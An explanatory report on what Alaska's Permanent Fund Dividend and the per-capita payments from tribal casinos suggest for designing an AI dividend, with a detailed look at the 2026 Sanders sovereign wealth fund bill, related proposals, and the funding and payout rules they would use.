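# What the Alaska dividend and tribal casino payments show about sharing the gains from advanced AI

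## The two dividend programs and the AI proposals that cite them

A resource dividend is a regular cash payment to every member of a population, funded by income from an asset or business that the population treats as common property. The United States has two long-running kinds. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly sum, the Permanent Fund Dividend, since 1982, from an investment fund that the state built with oil revenue. Some Native American tribes divide part of their casino profits equally among their enrolled members, in payments called per-capita payments. Both programs have drawn new attention because advanced AI may bring very large profits, known as an AI windfall, and several proposals would share that windfall through the same kind of payment, an AI dividend.

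If AI produces a windfall, anyone designing a dividend to share it will have to decide how to fund the payments, how much to pay and to whom, and how to keep a future government from spending the money on something else. Alaska and the tribes have been making these choices for decades and have reversed some of them.

### Alaska's Permanent Fund Dividend

In 1968 Humble Oil and Arco announced that they had struck oil on state land at Prudhoe Bay, on Alaska's Arctic coast. The next year the state auctioned drilling leases there for $900 million. Its annual budget at the time was about $100 million, Cliff Groh said in KTOO's *Alaska, Inc*. Some Alaskans wanted to save part or all of the money. Instead the state spent it within a few years on construction projects, student loans and a bonus program for older residents, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Historical Timeline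 of the Fund and APFC*. The money was gone before the first oil entered the pipeline in 1977, according to *The Alaska Permanent Fund*, an anniversary history by the corporation, which is the state body that manages the fund today.

The $900 million was not necessarily wasted, since a ten-year-old state had plenty to build, but many Alaskans remembered a fortune that had come and disappeared. In April 1975 a state legislator, Terry Gardiner, wrote to newspapers that people all over Alaska were asking, "What happened to the $900 million from Prudhoe Bay?" Persily (2026) recounts in *Permanent Fund Has Been Permanent for 50 Years* that this question did much to win support for a savings fund. Terrence Cole told PBS that Governor Jay Hammond used to say Alaskans had 900 million reasons to vote for one.

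Alaskans voted for the permanent fund in November 1976, by 75,588 to 38,518, as an amendment to the state constitution. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation reprints the text in *Alaska's Largest Renewable Financial Resource*. The amendment requires at least 25 percent of the state's mineral royalties and related income to go into the fund. The state may invest the principal, meaning the money paid in, but may not spend it. Income from the fund goes into the state's general budget "unless otherwise provided by law." The amendment does not promise anyone a dividend, which legislators created later by ordinary statute.

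The fund received its first deposit, $734,000, in February 1977. Legislators then argued for four years over whether it should invest for income or serve as a development bank. In 1980 they set up the corporation to invest the money and added $900 million of surplus oil revenue, the same sum that the 1969 sale had brought in. They also passed the first dividend law. It gave each adult $50 for every year of residence since statehood in 1959, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *Historical Timeline*. The US Supreme Court struck that law down in 1982 because the payments varied with length of residence, and legislators replaced it with an equal payment for everyone.

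The first checks went out on June 14, 1982. Each was for $1,000, which Persily calls an arbitrary, round number, and the money came from surplus oil revenue rather than the fund's earnings. The division explained in a note to its *Dividend Amount by Year* that each check covered three years, 1980 through 1982. That works out to $333 a year, about the same as the next two dividends, so the apparent drop in 1983 is mostly due to the first check combining three years of payments.

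By June 30, 2026, the fund held $91.9 billion, or roughly $124,000 per Alaska resident. Oil now adds little to it. In the year to that date, the fund earned a net income of $10.1 billion and received $535 million in new mineral royalties, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Board Approves Audited FY26 Financials and Advances FY28 Budget Proposal* (2026). The state withdrew $3.8 billion that year and spent most of it on public services. Dividends of $1,000 each for some 600,000 people cost about $0.6 billion.

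To qualify, a person must have lived in Alaska for the whole calendar year before the year of application and must intend to stay indefinitely, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Children qualify too, through an adult sponsor, so a family of four can collect four dividends. Everyone must apply each year between January 1 and March 31. The state denies the dividend to people who were imprisoned or sentenced for a felony during the qualifying year, and to some people with repeat misdemeanors. In 2024 it paid 624,489 people out of a population of 741,147, or 84 percent, according to the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments*.

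The amount has varied widely. A formula in state law set it from 1983 to 2015, and legislators have since set it in each year's budget. The table gives amounts for selected years, not adjusted for inflation.

| Year | Payment per person | People paid | Note |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | $1,000.00 | 470,897 | First payment, covering 1980 through 1982 |
| 1983 | $386.15 | 458,213 | First payment for a single year |
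| 1984 | $331.29 | 482,135 | Lowest on record |
| 1990 | $952.63 | 498,447 | |
| 2000 | $1,963.86 | 583,633 | Highest until 2008 |
| 2008 | $2,069.00 | 616,484 | A one-time state rebate came on top |
| 2012 | $878.00 | 641,644 | Lowest since 2005 |
| 2015 | $2,072.00 | 641,561 | Last year under the formula |
| 2016 | $1,022.00 | 638,178 | |
| 2020 | $992.00 | 630,937 | |
| 2022 | $3,284.00 | 625,912 | Highest on record |
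| 2023 | $1,312.00 | 624,354 | |
| 2024 | $1,702.00 | 624,489 | Includes $298.17 of energy relief |
| 2025 | $1,000.00 | more than 600,000 | Lowest on record after inflation |
| 2026 | $1,200.00 | nearly 600,000 | Includes $200 of energy relief |

The 1984 dividend was the smallest before adjusting for inflation, but the $1,000 paid in 2025 bought less than any earlier dividend, according to KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). The state announced a payment of $1,200 for 2026 in the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026). That amount consists of a $1,000 dividend and a $200 energy supplement. Payments to nearly 600,000 people were to begin on October 1, according to The Cordova Times' *$1,200 PFDs coming beginning Oct. 1* (2026). Someone who has collected every payment since 1982 has received about $55,000, an average of a little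 over $1,200 a year.

The Alaska dividend helps households, but a single large bill can use up most of it. Bohrer (2025), in *Alaskans get money every year from the state's oil wealth fund*, described Allyssa Canoy, a mother of two in Fairbanks, who was due $3,000 for the three of them and had just paid $2,600 for a delivery of heating fuel.

### Per-capita payments from tribal casinos

The tribal payments come from casino profits. Before 1988, the only tribes with gambling businesses were in Florida and California, and they offered just bingo and card games on a small scale, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Tribally Owned Casinos May Improve Economic Conditions on Reservations*. Congress passed the *Indian Gaming Regulatory Act* in October 1988, and large tribal casinos followed. The industry has recently taken in more than $40 billion a year.

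The act lets a tribe spend the profits only on running its own government, providing for the general welfare of its members, developing its economy, giving to charity or helping to pay for local government agencies. Cash payments to members count as general welfare, but the tribe must first draw up a revenue allocation plan and have the Secretary of the Interior approve it under Bureau of Indian Affairs rules. Where a tribe does pay, members who live off the reservation usually qualify too.

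Only some tribes pay their members from casino revenue. Akee, Jones and Simeonova explain in *Tribal Casinos, Economic Wellbeing, and Intergenerational Mobility* that tribes far from large cities are less likely to open a casino, and that others have decided against gambling for their own reasons. When a casino opens depends on negotiations with state and local governments. A tribe with a profitable casino may prefer to spend the money on public services. Akee reports in *Sharing the Wealth* that about 120 tribes had approved allocation plans in 2009, but a plan only permits a tribe to make payments, and there is no full count of the tribes that do.

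The payment amounts are even harder to determine, because tribes often keep them secret. Akee and colleagues report that they range from a few hundred dollars to tens of thousands. As sovereign governments, tribes have no duty to publish the figures, and Akee points out that a published payment can reveal how much the casino earns. The secrecy limits what researchers can learn. When Akee and colleagues matched tax and census records to tribal casinos, they could identify which places had applied for a payment plan, but their measure does not distinguish a tribe that pays $500 from one that pays $20,000.

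Much of the closer evidence therefore comes from one tribe, the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians in western North Carolina, which opened a casino in the mid-1990s. Its chief, Joyce Dugan, proposed giving every member a share of the profits, and payments began in 1996. The first was $595 each, according to Lapowski's *Free Money* (2017). Akee puts the average in the early years at about $4,000 to $5,000, and by 2016 each member was receiving roughly $12,000 a year, nearly twelve times that year's Alaska dividend. The 2016 figure seems plausible, because Lapowski reports that half of the casino's $300 million in annual profits went to about 15,000 members, or $10,000 each.

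The tribe's more recent papers give less information about the total. Blankenship (2026), the tribe's chief auditor, reviewed the payment of June 1, 2026, and reported no significant problems, but gave no amount. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians' *EBCI GenWell Program Plan Design* (2023) describes the tribe's program for making these payments as general welfare support. Members receive the money each June and December, or they can take monthly advances of up to $800 against it. Ten advances of $800 total $8,000, so the tribe presumably expected many members to be due at least that much in a year. Casino profits are also no longer the only source of payments. McKie's *Growing and growing* (2026) reported that in March 2026 the tribal council approved a separate payment from cannabis sales.

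Alaskan parents receive their children's dividends when they are paid, while the Eastern Band invests children's shares in a trust. Lapowski described one young man who had $105,000 waiting for him, after taxes, when he turned 18. Since April 2026, members aged 18 or older have been able to request a withdrawal every year. Those aged 18 or 19 must first have a high school diploma or equivalent and complete an online financial course, according to the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians' *2026 EBCI Minors Trust Fund GenWell Program Summary* (2026).

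### Terms from the research

A payment is universal if it goes to everyone in a population whatever their income, and unconditional if recipients need not work, look for work or spend the money in a particular way. Both programs come close to meeting these definitions, with exceptions such as Alaska's rule on felonies and the Eastern Band's diploma requirement. The U.S. Census Bureau counts the tribal payments among the earliest examples of universal basic income in the country. They resemble a basic income in form, but the term usually means enough money to cover basic needs, and Lapowski judged even the Cherokee payments too small to live on.

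Alaska's sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund that the state owns, is the largest in the United States. Such a fund can turn a one-time gain into a lasting income, but the yearly payment is small next to the amount invested. The Eastern Band instead pays adults out of current casino profits, so they get more money sooner, but the amount varies with those profits.

To find out what a payment does to people, researchers need some idea of how the same people would have fared without it. One way to get this is from a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control that gives some people a payment and not others. The Cherokee casino payments are a good example. In 1993 a team that included Jane Costello of Duke University began following 1,420 children in the region, 350 of them Cherokee, to study their mental health. When the casino later opened, Cherokee families started to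 receive money and their neighbors did not, and the team already had earlier records on both groups. The comparison is imperfect because a casino brings jobs as well as checks, and either could change a family's life. Alaska is harder to study this way. Nearly all its residents became eligible together, so the obvious comparison is with other states, which differ from Alaska in many respects besides the dividend.

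Much of the argument about dividends concerns work. The income effect is the fall in paid work when people receive money they did not earn. For example, a parent with an extra $12,000 a year might give up a second job. Akee and colleagues describe the tribal payments as a pure income effect, since a member gets the same sum however much the household earns. Unlike the many welfare benefits that shrink as wages rise, a flat dividend does not change how much someone gains from an extra hour of work, apart from any tax.

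The demand effect works in the opposite direction. Recipients spend their money, and the businesses that serve them may hire more people. Some of Canoy's dividend ends up paying a fuel company's drivers. Because the two effects can cancel out, a state's employment rate can stay steady even if some people work less, since others may find jobs in the shops where the dividend is spent.

### The AI proposals of 2026

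Advocates of an AI dividend mostly use Alaska as their precedent. In 2026, a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and proposals from AI companies cited the state's dividend as a model.

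## Choosing what the dividend is paid from

Oil built Alaska's fund, but the fund no longer depends on it. New oil revenue equaled 12.2 percent of the fund's value in 1982, 0.6 percent in 2016, and about the same in the year to June 2026. Most of what Alaskans call their oil money now comes from stocks, bonds, property and other investments around the world.

The change happened gradually. The fund's managers put the royalties into assets that have nothing to do with Alaska, and as those assets grew, each year's royalties mattered less. A crash in world stock markets would now hurt the fund more than a crash in the oil price, although cheap oil still leaves a hole in the state budget, which draws on the same fund. Norway has done the same thing on a larger scale. Its oil fund owns shares in thousands of companies and holds well over $2 trillion, more than $390,000 per citizen, according to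 Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*

A tribe that pays its members out of current casino profits has no fund to draw on when profits fall, but it also doesn't have to build one up before it starts paying. A fund that pays out 5 percent a year would need $240,000 invested per person to match the Eastern Band's 2016 payment, about twice what Alaska's fund holds per resident after half a century. The tribe also owns its casino outright, so it can decide how much of the profit to pay out.

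The designer of an AI dividend could copy Alaska by taxing AI companies and investing the money broadly, or copy the tribes by paying people directly from the companies' profits. Under the most prominent proposal of 2026, the public would instead receive shares in the AI companies and keep them.

### The bill to take half of each AI company

On June 18, 2026, Senator Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. The bill is formally a tax, but companies would pay it in newly issued shares rather than money. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the U.S. Treasury, which would then own half the company. Existing shareholders would keep their shares, but a founder who had owned 10 percent of the company would now own 5 percent. If the company later issued 10 million shares to employees or new investors, it would have to issue another 10 million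 to the government, so the public's stake would stay at half.

The tax applies to any company with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI. The definition of an AI business is broad, covering developers of models trained with at least 10^25 computing operations, AI data centers, the chips and other equipment inside them, and advanced robotics. The tax has no gradual phase-in, so a company with $199 million in AI receipts would owe nothing and a company with $201 million would owe half its shares. Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to split off the AI part, and the public would get half of only that part.

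A company that pays in shares instead of money keeps its cash and can go on building. The public also gets a large fund at once, worth about $7 trillion at current valuations, according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office.

The bill is unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*. But in a June 2026 survey, about seven in ten Americans supported making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund, Patrick Schena wrote in Fortune's *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (2026).

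### Where the cash would come from

Sanders's office estimates that a yearly payout of 5 percent could give everyone in America more than $1,000. The arithmetic is correct, since 5 percent of $7 trillion in shares is $350 billion, and the population is about 340 million. But shareholders get cash only when the company pays a dividend or when they sell their shares.

Under the Senate bill, no payout may require the fund to sell shares. The bill does not forbid the fund's managers from choosing to sell, although Roll Call reported that the fund could not sell shares at all. Sanders told reporters that the payouts would come from the companies' dividends, and acknowledged that many AI firms do not currently make a profit.

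The companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year in dividends for the fund to receive $350 billion, because other shareholders would own the other half of each company and collect the same dividend per share. Few AI companies pay anything close to 5 percent of their value. In 2025 Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia each paid dividends totaling less than 1 percent of their share price, and Amazon paid none. OpenAI and Anthropic have struggled to make a profit, and Zuckerman describes them as taking in tens of billions in revenue while spending hundreds of billions of investors' money. If the companies in the fund paid 1 percent on average, each American would get about $200 a year.

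Even $200 may be optimistic, because the bill would separate AI businesses from the older businesses that help pay for them. Alphabet's dividend, for example, comes largely from advertising profits. Nvidia's AI business is very profitable, but the company has returned far more money to shareholders by buying back its own stock than by paying dividends, and a buyback gives cash only to shareholders who sell.

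The fund could use its votes to demand bigger dividends. That would take money from the data centers and research that the companies' value depends on, and a company losing money would have to borrow to pay them.

Alaska avoids the problem because its managers can sell an investment that has risen in value and count the gain as income. An AI fund could do the same by selling a few percent of its shares each year, paying out some of the money and putting the rest into other assets, until it looked much like Alaska's. But Sanders also wants the public to have enough votes to block harmful decisions by AI companies, and every sale would reduce those votes. The bill is meant to provide both income and control, and the restriction on forced sales makes sense mainly for control.

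If the fund keeps its AI shares, households bear some of the risk that those shares will fall. The payout is a percentage of the fund's value, so a household that had come to count on $1,000 would get $500 if AI stocks halved. Sanders's office argues that the companies would bear the losses and the federal government would not. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but the dividend would still shrink. In this respect the proposed fund is closer to the Cherokee casino than to the Alaskan fund that the proposal cites, because it depends on a single industry.

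### The other proposals

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) came out in April, two months before the Sanders bill. It proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI, including people who own no investments. The plan left open where the first money would come from, and a passage quoted by Futurism said policymakers and AI companies should work that out together. OpenAI calls its proposals "intentionally early and exploratory". They also include higher taxes on capital gains at the top, on corporate income and perhaps on sustained returns from AI, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Such taxes could supply the fund with cash, which a gift of shares would not.

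President Trump has said that the government may take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, so that "the American public essentially becomes a partner." Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) describes a plan in which OpenAI would donate shares to a public fund and Anthropic would not take part. According to *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026), the administration has already taken 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel in place of a government grant and announced deals with more than two dozen other companies. The Intel stake had grown to five times what the government paid, but Intel suspended its dividend in 2024, so the gain would not fund payments until the government sold some shares. Fortune put the whole equity strategy at $27 billion, or about $80 per American.

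Zuckerman notes that economists on the left and right have raised an objection: a government running a deficit would have to borrow to set up a wealth fund. Alaska started its fund with oil money that it could afford to save. The objection is serious if the government buys shares, but much weaker if companies donate them or hand them over as a tax.

Anthropic's position is less clear. The Senate bill's findings quote the company as proposing a sovereign wealth fund to "distribute AI-derived wealth more equitably." In a June 2026 essay reported by Roll Call, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested other options. If AI permanently reduces the demand for labor, he wrote, governments could pay for a universal basic income by taxing the relevant companies or raising the capital gains tax, or they could give people their own capital accounts.

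Other countries are setting up AI funds too, including Britain, Canada, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, according to Fortune. Britain's has about $675 million. If it paid out 5 percent a year as a national AI dividend, each resident would get about 50 cents a year. A British AI dividend would need a far larger source of money, and most of the leading AI companies are American.

An older proposal, the Windfall Clause, relies on companies rather than governments. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed it in 2020 as a binding promise by an AI company to give away a share of its profits if they ever become extremely large. One threshold they discussed was an annual profit above 1 percent of the world's economic output, which today would be more than $1 trillion. Companies might accept such a clause because they do not expect to reach the threshold, so promising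 early costs them little. But the clause pays nothing below the threshold, even if AI puts many people out of work while competition keeps each company's annual profit at $100 billion.

The clause has had more influence as an idea than as a source of money. In 2026, Korinek and Lockwood's *Public Finance in the Age of AI* still classed windfall clauses as voluntary commitments, among the measures that could prepare for a much larger economic change. OpenAI's reported donation of shares would also be voluntary, but the public would own the shares from the first day.

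### Who controls the capital

These schemes could all pay the same person the same amount. Trammell and Ho argue in *Controlling the capital after AGI* (2026) that the schemes differ mainly in how much control people have over the assets that produce the money. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI and robots that could do essentially all human work. The table places some of the proposals on Trammell and Ho's scale, from least control to most.

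| Type of scheme | Who holds the capital | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropic giving | Private owners, who choose to share | Closest match for the Windfall Clause |
| Universal basic income | Private owners, whom the state taxes | Amodei's tax-funded income |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The state | Alaska; the Sanders bill |
| Universal basic capital | Individual citizens | Amodei's capital accounts |
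| Universal basic capital with "kill switches" | Individual citizens, who can also shut down the machines they own | A thought experiment |

The ranking reflects a worry about bargaining power. Workers today can strike, and governments need their taxes. If machines did all the work, people living on a basic income would have to trust the state to keep paying them and companies to keep obeying the state. Owners are in a stronger position because they can vote their shares and collect dividends wherever the company moves. The kill switch is the extreme case, because it gives citizens something like the power to strike by stopping the machines' work instead of their own.

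Trammell and Ho also cast doubt on the worry by noting that rich countries already make large payments to retired and disabled people whose labor has little market value, and that those payments need not stop. People who wanted more control could also use a basic income to buy shares themselves. Still, the ranking helps explain why someone might prefer the Sanders bill to a simple tax that raised the same amount. It also shows a weakness of the Alaskan model, in which residents own the fund only through their state government and cannot withdraw their share.

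### Taxing the gains without stopping the investment

Economists' standard advice is that governments should tax rent, which here means any return beyond what was needed to get someone to make the investment. Suppose a company will build a $1 billion data center only if it expects to earn $100 million a year, and the center earns $160 million. The first $100 million is the normal return and the other $60 million is rent. A government could take most of the $60 million and the company would still build the center. If the government also took half of the $100 million, the company might not build it.

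Oil is close to the ideal thing to tax, because no tax can reduce the amount in the ground, although a high enough tax will discourage drilling. Korinek and Lockwood suggest that an AI economy may contain similar fixed resources, such as radio spectrum, orbital slots for satellites and datasets that nobody can reproduce. A company with little competition could also earn large rents.

It is hard to tell rent apart from a reward for taking risks. If ten companies each spend $1 billion on AI and nine of them fail, the tenth may make a profit that looks outrageous, but perhaps no one would have funded any of the ten without the hope of a profit that size. In theory, a tax can handle this by letting companies deduct all their investment at once and by compensating them for losses at the same rate it taxes their gains. Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge that this is hard to do in practice. It would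 mean sending government money to failed AI companies.

The Sanders bill does not separate the normal return from the rent. It takes half the shares, and so half of both. This does not change much for investments that companies have already made, since the data centers already exist. A surprise tax on existing wealth is efficient in theory for the same reason. But Korinek and Lockwood consider such a tax impractical, because investors who have seen a government impose one will expect it to happen again.

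Under the bill, investors would know in advance that any startup that grew past $200 million in AI receipts would owe half its shares, and that a company already covered would owe half of any stock it issued later. An investor who needs a 10 percent return on new money would therefore have to find a project that earns 20 percent. This seems to be the strongest economic objection to the bill, and it applies most to young companies that depend on outside funding.

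Korinek and Lockwood are more favorable to public ownership when the government buys its stakes with tax revenue. They see the stakes as a kind of insurance. Governments now depend heavily on taxing wages, so if AI replaced many workers, they would lose revenue just as more people needed help. Shares in AI companies would probably be rising in value then. If AI disappoints, the shares earn little, but people still have their jobs. Futurism objects that OpenAI's fund would tie the public's welfare to the tech industry's booms and busts. These points can both be right, because AI shares protect well against AI succeeding and putting people out of work but poorly against a crash that causes an ordinary recession.

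Taxes on AI could also fund a dividend without any shares changing hands. Korinek and Lockwood prefer taxes on consumption, including the AI services people buy for themselves, as long as people still do most of the buying. They advise against taxing computing hardware to raise money at this stage, except as a fallback, because such taxes discourage investment. They think the government would have to tax capital itself in a more distant economy where AI systems own the capital and reinvest most of what they produce, because a sales tax would then miss most of the value.

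They ask how much of a growing stock of capital the government should take each year. In their simplest model, the best yearly tax rate is 1 − β, where β measures how much people value consumption next year compared with consumption now. If β is 0.96, the government takes 4 percent of the capital each year and leaves the rest to grow. The rate rises to about 11 percent in a version where untaxed capital would grow by 20 percent a year and people are less willing to wait for their share. The model is very simple, but it gives one reason why a fast-growing AI economy might support a more generous dividend than Alaska's fund can.

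### Whether AI is like oil

Alaska already owned the land, so it did not have to take the oil from anyone, and the companies knew about the royalty before they started drilling. The Eastern Band likewise owns its casino. The large AI companies are private businesses that raised money from investors who expected to keep the returns. Whether or not the Sanders bill is fair, it differs from Alaska's arrangement because it would change the terms after those investors had put in their money.

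Oil also stays where it is. A company that dislikes Alaska's royalties can leave, but it cannot take the oil field with it. An AI company can move its headquarters and choose where to put its next data center. The Senate bill tries to address this by still treating some companies as American after a foreign firm acquires them. The rule would apply if the old shareholders owned more than half of the new company, or if the managers stayed mostly in the United States along with at least a quarter of the group's staff, pay, assets or income. A company with substantial business in its new home country could avoid the rule.

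A fund that owns shares would keep receiving dividends wherever the company moved, as Trammell and Ho point out. But this protects the public's stake only in companies that already exist, and doesn't stop founders from starting new companies in London or Singapore.

Sanders argues that AI does come from a common resource, human knowledge. The findings in the bill describe AI as "a public resource that derives its economic value from humanity's collective intelligence." Companies trained their models on books, songs, scientific papers, computer code and ordinary conversations, mostly without asking or paying the people who produced them. On this view, the public is like a landowner who discovers that someone has been pumping oil from under the property for years.

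Critics deny that this gives the government a claim to the companies. A post on Reason's website called the plan dangerous, unconstitutional and an expropriation of AI firms. Wilkins and Tucker cite the post as an example of opposition from the free-market right. One reply to the common-knowledge argument is that using knowledge, unlike using oil, does not deplete it. Another is that every business depends on common knowledge. A drug company relies on centuries of chemistry that it did not pay for, and most people think it should pay ordinary taxes rather than hand over half its stock. AI companies used a great deal of private engineering and computing power to turn the common knowledge into a useful product.

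The reply is a good answer to the claim that AI is simply public property, but it does not answer the whole argument. A drug company does not usually copy millions of people's work to build a product that may then compete with them. That complaint, though, is a reason to pay the writers and programmers whose work the companies used, not to pay everyone equally. It also applies to some of the companies in the bill much more than others. A company that trains a chatbot on novels has plainly used other people's writing, but the bill would also take half of a company that makes chips or runs a data center.

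Some of the knowledge used to train AI models came from people outside the United States. The bill's findings call for AI's wealth to benefit humanity, but its payments would go only to people in the United States. They would get the full amount even if they had never published anything, while a French novelist whose books helped to train the models would get nothing.

The case for taxing rents avoids most of this dispute because it does not depend on who created the wealth, but someone still has to work out how much of an AI company's profit is rent. The common-knowledge argument does not include a figure either, and the bill's findings do not explain why the public's share should be half.

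Public ownership could also change what the public wants from its government. Kimball (2026) warns in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* that the plan would give the government a reason never to let those companies fail. The bill forbids using the fund to bail them out, but Congress could use other money. Voters whose yearly payment rose and fell with AI stocks might also hesitate to support a safety rule that would cut the companies' profits. A diversified fund like Alaska's weakens that incentive because no single company or industry determines the size of the payment.

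## Setting the amount and the payout rule

The same fund can support very different dividends. Alaska paid each eligible resident $1,200 in 2026, but a formula still in state law would have paid roughly $3,800, according to News From The States. The state stopped following that formula in 2016 to help balance its budget. In 2018 legislators adopted a second rule, which limits how much they may take from the fund each year but doesn't set how much of that goes to dividends. The Sanders bill uses a version of the second rule that averages the fund's value over a much shorter period, which matters a great deal if AI stocks fall.

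### Alaska's income formula

The older formula starts from the fund's net income, which includes rent, interest, company dividends and the profit on investments the managers have sold. A rise in a share's price doesn't count until the managers sell the share.

Under the statute reprinted in FindLaw's *Alaska Statutes Title 37. Public Finance § 37.13.140. Income* (2025), the state adds up this income for the last five fiscal years, which end on June 30, and takes 21 percent of the total. Half of that amount goes to dividends. Because 20 percent of five years' income equals the average for one year, dividends get slightly more than half of an average year's income.

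The Alaska Legislature's *SJR 1*, a file on a proposed constitutional amendment, includes the state's own calculation for 2014.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Net income, fiscal years 2010 to 2014 | $11,760 million |
| Take 21 percent | $2,469.6 million |
| Take half for dividends | $1,234.8 million |
| Add money left in the dividend account | $10.6 million |
| Subtract state expenses and running costs | $36.0 million |
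| Subtract a reserve for earlier years' dividends | $0.8 million |
| Total to divide | $1,208.6 million |
| Divide by about 641,500 people | $1,884 each |

The $36 million deduction reduced each recipient's dividend by about $56. The law lets the state use dividend money to run the program and to protect people who would otherwise lose public assistance because of the dividend, according to the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Permanent Fund Dividend Statutes and Regulations* (2021).

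The 2013 payment had been only $900. About 40 percent of the increase came from dropping 2009, a recession year, from the five-year average, which was how Fox News (2015) explained the jump. The rest came from the fund's 2014 income. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation (2015) reported that the money for dividends rose by $630 million, so the five-year total must have risen by about $6 billion. The fund had $3.5 billion of income in 2014, so it must have lost about $2.5 billion in 2009.

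The formula also makes the dividend depend on when managers sell. In fiscal 2014 the fund gained $6.8 billion, but the formula counted only the $3.5 billion it had received in cash or realized by selling assets. The corporation says it invests for long-term returns and doesn't aim for a particular level of realized gains. Still, the formula could tempt managers to sell assets if they were under pressure to produce a bigger check.

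An AI fund that never sold its shares would pay little under this formula. Suppose it held $7 trillion of stock and the companies paid out 1 percent a year. The fund would have $70 billion of income, and the formula would give each American about $108, however fast the share prices rose.

### The percent-of-value draw

Under the 2018 rule, legislators may take a fixed percentage of the whole fund's average market value, regardless of its income. The rate was 5.25 percent at first, according to Justia's *2018 Alaska Statutes* (2018), and fell to 5 percent in July 2021.

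The average covers "the first five of the preceding six fiscal years." For the budget year that began in July 2026, the state averages 2021 through 2025 and leaves out 2026. The fund's values for those five years were $81.5 billion, $75.9 billion, $77.6 billion, $80.0 billion and $84.7 billion, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *The Fund*. They average $79.9 billion, and 5 percent of that is $4.0 billion. Because the state leaves out the latest year, legislators know the amount before they finish the budget.

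While a fund is growing, a draw based on a long average takes less than the stated percentage of the fund's current value. Alaska's $4.0 billion draw was only about 4.3 percent of the $91.9 billion its fund held when the budget year began. If an AI fund grew by 20 percent a year, a 5 percent draw on a five-year average would take about 3.6 percent of the fund's latest value.

Gains in the fund's value also take years to feed fully into the annual draw. The fund's value rose by about a quarter in the year to June 2021, but the next year's draw fell slightly because the rate had just dropped to 5 percent. The draw rose by 9 percent the year after that. The legislature's finance director, Alexei Painter, said the record year would take several years to show up fully, according to the Juneau Empire's *Permanent fund earnings were record-breaking, but annual draws are average*.

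The rule has steadied the state's withdrawals but not the dividends. Under the old system, the fund's yearly transfer went into a separate dividend account. Since fiscal 2019 it has gone into the state's general budget, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Fund Financial History & Projections*, and legislators decide how to divide it. Some favor giving 75 percent to public services and 25 percent to dividends. That split guided the dividend for two years without becoming law, the Juneau Empire reported. It would have produced a dividend of about $1,670 in 2026. Paying the old formula's full amount would have cost $2.47 billion, according to the Juneau Independent, or more than 60 percent of the draw.

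Alaska calculates the draw on the whole fund but can take the money only from an account called the earnings reserve, which holds realized income. If that account ran low, the state might be unable to make the full draw even with a very large fund. The fund's trustees want to merge the reserve with the rest of the fund for this reason, as they explain in the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *49 Forward* (2025).

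### A share of the year's casino profit

The tribal calculation is simpler. A tribe that gives its members a fixed share of casino profit multiplies the profit by that share and divides by the number of members. The formula doesn't average profits across years, so if the Eastern Band's profit fell by 30 percent, a payment of $10,000 would fall to $7,000.

Profit usually varies more than revenue. A casino that takes in $100 million and spends $70 million makes a profit of $30 million. If its revenue drops by 20 percent and it cannot cut its costs, its profit drops to $10 million and members lose two-thirds of their payment.

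Something like this happened in 2020, when tribal casinos closed in the spring because of the Covid-19 pandemic. Tribal gambling revenue fell by about 20 percent that fiscal year, from $34.6 billion to $27.8 billion, according to the National Indian Gaming Commission. If a tribe pays members a fixed share of casino profit, their checks shrink when profit falls, and a closed casino may make no profit at all. Casinos could save some money by sending staff home, and a tribe with savings could top up its payments. There is no national record of how much members lost.

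An AI dividend paid directly from company profits would have the same weakness. Payments would also stop in any year when the companies spent everything they earned on new data centers.

### What the Sanders bill would pay

The bill would let Congress take 5 percent of the AI fund's average market value each year, minus the cost of running the fund. For a $7 trillion fund, that comes to about $1,030 per person.

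That is the most the rule could pay from a fund of this size. Congress would still have to approve the money each year, and the bill also allows the money to go to health care, education, housing and a healthy environment. If Congress copied Alaska's 75-25 split, each person would get about $257.

According to the U.S. Senate text, the average covers the month-end values within a single fiscal year. The payout falls in that same year, so nobody would know the exact amount until the year was over. Congress would have to approve an estimate or pay people afterward.

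Some of the values would also be estimates. If a company's shares did not trade on a market, the Treasury could use the price from the latest private sale or an appraisal, and would have to update it only once a year. After a crash, the fund could keep basing its payouts on the old price for months.

### If the fund loses half its value

Suppose the fund has been worth $7 trillion for many years, then falls to $3.5 trillion at the start of a fiscal year and stays there. The table shows the payment per person under the bill, under a five-year average that includes the current year, and under Alaska's timing. In this example, all the money goes to dividends and there are no running costs.

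| Year | Sanders bill | Five-year average | Alaska's timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | $1,029 | $1,029 | $1,029 |
| 1 | $515 | $926 | $1,029 |
| 2 | $515 | $824 | $1,029 |
| 3 | $515 | $721 | $926 |
| 4 | $515 | $618 | $824 |
| 5 | $515 | $515 | $721 |
| 6 | $515 | $515 | $618 |
| 7 | $515 | $515 | $515 |

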